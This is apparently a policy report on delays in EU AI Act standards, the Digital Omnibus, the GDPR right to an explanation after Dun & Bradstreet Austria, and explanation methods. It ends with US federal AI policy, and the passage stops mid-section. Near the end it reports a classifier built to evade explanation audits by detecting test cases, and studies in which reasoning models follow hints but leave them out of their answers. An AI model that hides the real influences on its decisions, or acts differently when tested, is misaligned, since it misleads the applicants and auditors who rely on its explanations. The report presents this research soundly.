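CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries, are responsible for this work. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its request on 22 May 2023, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration. Lawmakers had not yet agreed on the Act, so its text could still change when the committee started writing the detailed rules.

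The committee missed its first deadline of April 2025. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. To make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would still go to public enquiry, a consultation run through the national members. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC could skip the final vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if they skipped the vote, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version.

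The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). In late October the European Parliament still counted it as the only harmonised standard. JTC 21 has also published technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, among other documents, but following them does not give a presumption of conformity. Portail Qualité lists 18 JTC 21 publications, with 35 more in development.

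The other drafts are well behind. The draft on logging reached public enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months later than planned (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026). The draft on risk management was open for comment in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to the German standards body DIN (2026). That standard is very unlikely to be ready by the end of the year.

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps take. Its enquiry began shortly after late October 2025, and it reached the Official Journal a little under a year later. At that pace, the risk management standard would arrive around the end of summer 2027, about three months before the first group of duties begins to apply. That is little time to redesign a product, and a single dispute over the text could delay the standard by that long.

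### Why existing standards did not fill the gap

Companies already had two well-known documents on managing AI. One is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers an "AI management system", the policies and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. To meet the standard, the organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An independent certifier can check this and issue a certificate.

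NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and free, and nobody issues a certificate for it. Its four functions are "govern" (setting policies and assigning responsibility), "map" (working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), "measure" (testing) and "manage" (deciding which risks to treat first and acting on them). The framework describes the qualities of a trustworthy system in more detail than a typical management standard, but it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, just as Article 15 leaves "appropriate" undefined.

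The EU could have saved time by adopting the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but the AI Office signalled in May 2024 that it only partly matched the Act, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the standard with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It found nothing in the standard on reporting serious incidents under the Act, dealing with authorities or planning a conformity assessment. Article 17 also calls for design checks on each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's processes and lets the organisation choose which controls to apply.

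Because of that last difference, a certificate does not show that a given system is safe. The screening tool, for example, finds all the qualified men but only 60% of the qualified women. Its maker could test it, record the gap, have the responsible manager accept the risk and schedule a review for next year. An auditor of the management system might find every step in order. The certificate would be accurate, but the tool would still reject 20 of every 50 qualified women. Good management makes somebody more likely to notice such a gap, and the records help an inspector find it later, but neither means the tool has passed a test.

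EN 18286 has a milder form of the same limit, because its subject is how a company manages its work. A provider that follows it perfectly still has no harmonised standard for accuracy, data or human oversight. The standard does give companies a clearer route to compliance with Article 17, and it ties their procedures to the Act's own requirements, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstated its effect in announcing that it "changes everything".

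### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have consultants declare their clients and release meeting minutes.

The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards. The group argued that if these documents are law, the public should be able to see who writes them.

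The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity driven by the market and based on consensus, and that it has no power to interfere in technical content. It added that it writes the request for standards and can refuse to list a standard that falls short of the law. Seven of its officials observe the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen staff reviewed all the drafts. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after it is listed.

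CEN-CENELEC argues that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small firms, academics and civil society, and has a task group on inclusiveness. Some support for this comes from outside industry. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the consumer body ANEC as having contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

ETUC (2026), the European trade union confederation, told standards officials in January that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part in standards work. National bodies cast the votes, and the confederation does not have 34 experts to lobby 34 of them. It can submit a formal opinion, but it described this right as "nice to have" with "limited teeth".

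The emergency measures strengthen the unions' objection. Public enquiry is when outsiders who missed years of meetings can still comment. If CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, a valid objection may change only the second edition, while companies already have a presumption of conformity from the first. The Commission could refuse to list a flawed standard, but it would do so under pressure from a fixed deadline.

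Outsiders cannot easily check the claim that large companies dominate, because the evidence they need is what the complaint asked for. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho acknowledged the Commission's efforts at inclusiveness but treated the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and membership as unresolved. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness from the standards bodies.

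### How the Omnibus moved the dates

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The law is dated 8 July 2026. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July.

For the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The European Union explains in the preamble that standards, substitute specifications and guidance were all late, as were the national authorities that should enforce the rules. It adds that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

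The Commission originally proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or on those two dates at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies can now plan around these dates, but the duties will begin even if the standards do not yet exist, unless lawmakers postpone the duties again.

The postponement will have a lasting effect because the Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unchanged without ever meeting Articles 9 to 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Most software changes often, which limits the exemption, but the company first judges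 whether a change is significant.

### Competitiveness and the charge of buying time

The delay also fit a wider change in EU policy. In April 2025, seven months before the Omnibus, the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, an investment strategy meant to help Europe catch up with the United States and China. It mainly promises more computing power, including a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. The plan is not binding on companies, but it offered them a help desk for working through the AI Act and invited them to point out where the rules created uncertainty.

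Philip Haynes, an emeritus professor of public policy, describes the law as a shift from managing risk and protecting rights towards removing barriers for business. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, he writes that large technology companies lobbied for more time and that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks also welcomed the delay.

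The shortage of standards seems to have been a good reason for some delay, since both deadlines had been missed before the Commission made its proposal. But it does not explain why the Omnibus also moved machinery into separate rules and softened the duty to train staff in AI. The Act also lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity, when standards bodies miss a deadline. The Commission had not done so. The push for competitiveness helps to explain why lawmakers preferred delay to writing the missing rules themselves.

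The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time. Some civil-society groups, by contrast, saw the same changes as a retreat from hard-won rights.

Raposo is largely right about Annex III. A company selling a hiring tool will face almost the same requirements under Articles 9 to 15 in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. Smaller firms get a simplified form for the technical file and lower maximum fines, but they must still meet the same level of accuracy. Raposo's criticism is less fair for product manufacturers, because the narrower definition of a safety component removes some systems from the high-risk category. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product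 law protects people equally well, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice.

According to the preamble, companies need more time because they need standards. That is reasonable up to a point, since a rule that nobody can test is hard to obey and enforce. But the value of the delay then depends on how JTC 21 uses it. The Omnibus will have helped if the standards on risk management, data and accuracy arrive by mid-2027, but if they slip by another six months, Europe will be in the same position as in July 2026.

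### The labelling duties that went ahead

Article 50 of the Act followed a different course. It contains four disclosure duties, which apply to many systems that are not high-risk:

- Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial.
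- Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally planned. The Omnibus extended the deadline only for providers whose generators were already on the market by then, giving them until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

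This is partly because such duties are easier to check. An inspector can open a conversation with a bank's chatbot to see whether it tells customers that it is a machine, and no committee has to define a threshold for passing first.

Compliance with the marking duty is harder to judge. The Act requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", which is no more precise than its requirement for "appropriate" accuracy. An inspector has to decide, for example, whether a hidden watermark that survives compression but not cropping is robust, and no harmonised European standard answers that question. The Act provides for a code of practice on marking, but according to the Omnibus's preamble, following such a code gives no presumption of conformity.

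Lawmakers let the marking duty start without a standard. Marking is a single task for a provider, whereas the high-risk chapter requires a company to rebuild its testing, data and record-keeping at once, and a company that guesses the requirements wrong could have to withdraw its product. From December 2026 companies must mark synthetic images, but the accuracy duty for systems that decide who gets a job interview begins a year later.

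## The right to have an automated decision explained

People in the EU can ask why a computer turned them down even before the high-risk rules apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether that phrase gave people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that it does.

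### A contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the judgment as CK, on the basis of an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

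The company had given CK only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, although the operator had refused her for poor credit. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the company had done enough, even though it had sent her nothing new since the ruling.

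CK challenged the city before Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. In the expert's view, the company had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced for other people under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

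In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. The judges answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK won her case against the company.

### What the company must explain

The judges reasoned that the purpose of the information is to help a person use her right under the GDPR to contest certain automated decisions, which she can hardly do without understanding the reasons for them. They concluded that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

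The word "actually" matters in CK's case because a plausible account of some other calculation is not enough. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the one the company showed her, she can have access to the real profile, and the company must explain how it arrived at a different result.

The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A formula with forty coefficients may be complete and correct, but most customers could not tell from it which entry to dispute. The company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it must still make clear which personal data it used and how.

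The judges found formulas insufficient as explanations, but did not call them useless. The Vienna expert wanted the formula for a different purpose, so that somebody could recalculate the score.

The judges suggested that it could be enough, for example, to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. They left the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough in her case.

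### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

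This prevents a company from deciding for itself what to keep secret. It also means CK may have to trust an official to check the calculation, which only helps her if the official can understand it. The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers on 11 March, twelve days after the judgment, to make credit-scoring companies aware of the duty.

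### The GDPR beside the AI Act

The right to information in Article 15 of the GDPR mainly concerns the decisions described in Article 22, which are those "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can also give their point of view, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

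In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Without this ruling, the scoring company could have said that the lender made the decision, and the lender could have said that it did not know how the score was produced. Article 22 still does not apply if an employee really weighs the score against other evidence, because the decision is then not solely automated.

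Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers some of those decisions. It applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a person made the final choice. Checks on people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes, so a case like CK's could fall under both laws. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

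| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on a high-risk system in Annex III (except critical infrastructure), with such effects, that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data | The deployer |
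| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Left to national law |
| Position in December 2026 | In force, with amendments under negotiation | Start date unclear |

Deployers often buy the system from someone else. A bank can say that it used a scoring tool and that debt was a main element of its decision, but it depends on the supplier for any more detailed explanation. South Korea's AI law also contains a duty to explain.

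### When Article 86 starts

The original start date was 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still shows. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the Digital Omnibus kept the Act's general start date and postponed only certain duties and categories of system. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so read literally, it may already apply.

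However, the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) treats the postponement to December 2027 as covering deployers' obligations as well as providers', though it does not single out Article 86. A bank could argue that a right tied to high-risk systems has no effect until the high-risk rules apply. That seems the more practical reading, but the literal one is defensible, and a careful deployer would prepare for it.

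The dispute will matter little to most people before the end of 2027. Article 26 of the Act will require deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them, but that duty has been postponed. Until it applies, many people who might have the right to an explanation will not know that such a system was used.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR's rules may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending them in another part of its Digital Omnibus package. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament to adopt its position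 in February. Articles 15 and 22 therefore still applied unchanged in early December 2026.

One proposal concerns the contract exception in Article 22. A customer can now object that an automated decision was not "necessary" because an employee could have made it, and the Commission wanted to rule out that objection. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) complained that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A first Council compromise dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Part of it came back in the preamble to a June draft, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), which contained the clarification that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take.

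The same draft deals with people who abuse the right of access, for example by provoking a refusal so that they can claim compensation. This should not affect CK, because she wanted to dispute a decision, which the Court of Justice regards as the main purpose of the right. But a company that wanted to stall would have another argument for doing so.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

None of these laws requires a particular method for producing explanations. The points comparison that US lenders can use does not work when inputs interact, for instance when debt counts for more if income is low.

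A common solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised it for machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP. The inputs take the place of the players, and the change in the score takes the place of the winnings. For input *i*, the formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

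*N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's score when only the inputs in *S* have the applicant's real values. The bracket is the change in the score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction weights each change so that the result is the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose a model uses only income and debt. Running it four times gives these scores:

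| Inputs with the applicant's real values | Score |
|---|---|
| None (a typical applicant) | 50 |
| Income only | 60 |
| Debt only | 30 |
| Income and debt | 35 |

With two inputs there are only two orders, so each has a weight of one half. Adding income first raises the score from 50 to 60, while adding it after debt raises it from 30 to 35. Debt lowers the score from 50 to 30 if it comes first, and from 60 to 35 if it comes second:

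- Income: ½ × (60 − 50) + ½ × (35 − 30) = +7.5
- Debt: ½ × (30 − 50) + ½ × (35 − 60) = −22.5

These add up to −15, the difference between the typical applicant's 50 and this applicant's 35. Shapley values always add up to such a difference, and an auditor can check that they do.

The total hides an interaction between income and debt. Income alone adds 10 points and debt alone removes 20, which would leave a score of 40. The interaction lowers the real score to 35, and the method splits the extra loss of 5 equally between the two inputs. It therefore credits income with 7.5 points, although income added either 10 or 5 in the actual runs.

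The answer also depends on the typical applicant chosen as the starting point. Comparing the same person with people who were only just approved would generally give different figures. A model with 20 inputs has 2²⁰ groups of inputs to run, about a million, so a company usually estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut designed for its type of model.

### What would have changed the answer

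A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without describing the model's internal workings. The explanation is based on the input *x′* that is closest to the applicant's real input *x* and gets the desired result. If approval requires a score of at least 45 from the model *f*, finding *x′* means minimizing the distance *d(x, x′)* while keeping *f(x′)* ≥ 45.

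The applicant in the example scored 35, so the lender refused her. With her real income and a typical debt, she would have scored 60 and got the loan. With her real debt and a typical income, she would have scored 30. The lender could therefore write that she would have been approved with a typical level of debt.

A smaller change might have been enough, but the four runs cannot show how small. Suppose she owes €20,000, a typical applicant owes €5,000, and the score rises at a constant rate as the debt falls from one to the other. She needs 10 points, which is 40% of the 25-point rise from 35 to 60, so the lender could tell her that owing €6,000 less, or €14,000, would have been enough. If the score does not rise at a constant rate, the lender has to run the model at more levels of debt to find the right figure.

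This is close to the kind of explanation the judges suggested in CK's case. For most customers, it is probably more useful than knowing that debt contributed −22.5 points, because it better helps the applicant check whether the lender recorded her debt correctly and see how large a change would have mattered.

But the lender can choose which counterfactual to give. If a different postcode would also have changed the decision, it might mention only the debt. A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee a different decision later, since the lender may have replaced its model by the time she pays off the debt.

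### The same explanation for different models

Neither method shows what happened inside the model. A second model could score the same four cases at 50, 57.5, 27.5 and 35. Its income and debt effects add up with no interaction, yet it has the same Shapley values as the first, +7.5 and −22.5. A letter giving only those two figures could describe either model.

The difficulty remains even with complete information about the scores. One model might subtract points for debt directly, while another uses the pattern of income and debt to predict whether the applicant is a single parent, and then subtracts points for that. If the two models give the same score for every possible applicant, their Shapley values and counterfactuals will also be the same, because both explanation methods use only a model's inputs and outputs.

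A company could exploit software that explains a classifier's decisions by testing it on artificial cases. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), using data on criminal defendants and other datasets. They built a classifier that decided real cases by race but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial ones. The software could then attribute the decisions to harmless factors.

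The applicant still learns something true from an accurate counterfactual. Lowering her recorded debt would have changed the decision, so in the ordinary sense her debt was a cause of the refusal. Someone investigating discrimination needs to know more, either from the model's internals or from tests across many applicants.

### Whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which seems to make their decisions easier to explain. It would be acceptable for a lender to copy this text into a refusal letter only if the text mentioned the factors that actually influenced the answer. Researchers call this property faithfulness.

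Anthropic tested this in 2025 on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long chain of thought is not evidence of faithfulness.

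Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

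Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Models may therefore be most likely to disclose the influences that look most suspicious, and less likely to disclose ordinary pressure to agree.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young thinks this is partly because his hints were more explicit and his judge (another AI model) accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. When he judged the same 10,276 cases with a different automated procedure, the overall figure rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. A rule requiring models to be "80% faithful" would therefore also have to specify the test.

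A refused applicant might see only the model's final answer, so how that answer differs from the reasoning matters most to her. In a rough keyword count, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The prompt may explain some of the gap, because it asked for exactly one option and a short answer has little room for an explanation. Whatever the cause, the final answers often omitted what had influenced the model.

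Exam questions with planted hints differ from real decisions such as those on loan applications. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions using more natural questions, and found that reasoning models were more faithful than other models but still not entirely faithful. All these tests used older models than those companies were adopting in late 2026, but they are still a good reason not to treat a model's account of its own reasoning as proof. Such an account can help someone look for faults, since a suspicious sentence is worth investigating, but the absence of one does not show that the model is free of faults.

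Interpretability research tries to check a model's internal calculations directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it clearly described carrying the one, as children learn at school, but the tracing pointed to a different method.

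This kind of tracing could in principle detect a false explanation that Shapley values and counterfactuals would miss, but it was far from ready for routine legal use. The researchers reported that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the mechanism.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that organisations should use models that people can understand in the first place, at least where a mistake could seriously harm someone.

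She first points out that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the person reading it cannot tell whether it misdescribes theirs.

Rudin also disputes that organisations must give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her main evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as age, income or past convictions. One of her example models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate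 as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that courts were using.

A defendant can see at once whether such a model has miscounted his offences. He can also see that it treats young men more harshly, and object to that. Readable rules can still be unfair, but people can see the unfairness and dispute it.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Rudin's milder alternative would require a company selling a black box to report how accurate readable models are. An auditor could check that report, so the milder proposal is closer to an enforceable requirement than a general call for explainability is.

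Her critics reply that her argument assumes readable models perform as well as opaque ones, which is not always true. Readable models do well on short tables but less well on medical scans, recorded speech or free text. In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked whether a cancer patient should prefer a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate or an AI surgeon that cured 90% but could not explain how it worked. Many patients would reasonably choose the AI surgeon.

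Zachary Lipton raised a different objection in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which first appeared in 2016, arguing that simple types of model are not always easy to understand. A linear formula with hundreds of carefully engineered inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

There is also evidence that readable models do not always help their users. In experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following its good advice, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

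Rudin's argument is stronger for a credit check like CK's. The inputs are usually a table of facts, and any gain in accuracy from a complex model has to justify giving customers explanations that may be wrong. Hinton's surgeon is a different case because the patient can judge the treatment by its results and chooses it herself, whereas CK did not choose the company that scored her. EU law is less strict than Rudin would be, since the GDPR allows a company to use a complex model as long as it can explain the result.

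### What the standards ask for and what an auditor could test

Three documents give more detailed advice on explanations. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312), the American guidance, distinguishes an explanation's truth from its usefulness. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers the transparency of autonomous systems. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification published in 2025, covers ways of making machine-learning models explainable.

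| Document | What it asks for | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| NIST IR 8312 | Reasons for each output, in a form the audience understands and that is true to the system's process. The system should also work only within its limits. | Whether reasons accompany the outputs, whether readers understand them, and whether the system declines cases it was not built for |
| IEEE 7001 | A transparency level from 0 to 5 for each group, such as users, accident investigators and the wider public | Whether the system has the functions that its claimed level requires |
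| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | No fixed result. It describes methods and how they suit different people and stages of a system's life. | Whether the company documented its aims and had reasons for its choice of method |

IEEE 7001 is the easiest of the three to audit because its levels describe things a system can or cannot do. For users, level 1 requires a manual or similar information. At level 3 they can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. An inspector can check whether these functions exist by using them. Checking whether the answers are true takes more work, and a fluent but false answer could easily pass a superficial check.

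The NIST document does not set a minimum level of accuracy for explanations. The ISO/IEC specification is useful for choosing a method, but a company could follow it carefully and still send out misleading explanations. None of the three is a harmonised European standard, so following them does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and the GDPR has no mechanism that would give them this effect.

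A practical audit could still draw on all three. Suppose a lender's refusal letters each name a change that would have led to approval. The auditor takes 200 letters, makes the stated change to each applicant's data and runs the model again. If 188 applicants are now approved, 94% of the letters were right. The auditor could also ask ordinary readers what each letter means, and test the system on kinds of applications it was never designed to handle.

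For this to work, the lender has to keep the exact version of the model and the data it used for each decision. The auditor needs access to both, which the GDPR lets a data protection authority demand. Somebody also has to decide whether 94% is good enough. The audit would catch letters that do not match the decisions they are meant to explain. According to the Vienna court, CK received an explanation with this problem. The company described a customer with very good credit, but the phone operator had refused her for poor credit. The audit would not show whether the model had reached its answers by guessing who was a single parent.

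## The United States federal government: voluntary testing and unpassed bills

The United States has no general federal statute on AI. Credit law requires lenders to explain a refusal, even when they use AI, though it does not mention the technology. No comparable federal law requires the developer of a frontier model to test it, publish a safety framework or report an accident. Federal policy has come mainly from the White House, through a strategy and a series of executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies. An executive order cannot create a new duty for a private company unless a statute already allows it, and a later president can revoke it.

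### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan is an investment strategy that recommends more than 90 actions for federal agencies. Its stated aim is to win a race against China.

Much of the plan concerns infrastructure. It directs agencies to offer federal land for data centres and power plants and to speed up their environmental permits. To increase adoption, agencies are to set up sites where companies can test AI under relaxed rules, and the government and armed forces are to use more AI themselves. The Commerce Department is to put together packages of American chips, models and software for export to allied countries, so that those countries do not buy Chinese systems.

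The plan also calls for lighter regulation. Agencies are to find and repeal rules that hold AI back, and those that hand out AI funding are to consider whether a state's own AI rules would make the funding less effective. The government influences companies through its budget, permits and purchasing. For instance, it is to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias, a condition that applies only to companies that want the contract.

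On explainability, the plan acknowledges that developers often cannot say why a large model produced a given output, which makes such models hard to trust in defence. It recommends a government research programme on interpretability but does not ask companies to provide any explanations.

### The order against state AI laws

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the ban. On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried to achieve something similar without Congress by signing an order against state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

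The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose part of their federal broadband money. The independent regulators for communications and consumer protection were to consider whether federal rules could override state ones. The president's advisers were to draft a bill that would override state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

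None of this repealed a state law. Displacing state law with federal law, called preemption, requires an act of Congress or a regulation authorized by one. Without either, the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The threat to funding may have more effect, because it can discourage a legislature from passing a law.

The White House argues that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies down, and that start-ups would suffer most because they cannot afford the lawyers needed to comply with them all. It adds that a large state with strict rules effectively sets policy for the others, since few developers will build a separate model for each state.

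### Thirty days of early access

In 2026 the administration became more interested in what the models could do. On 2 June the president signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), and gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

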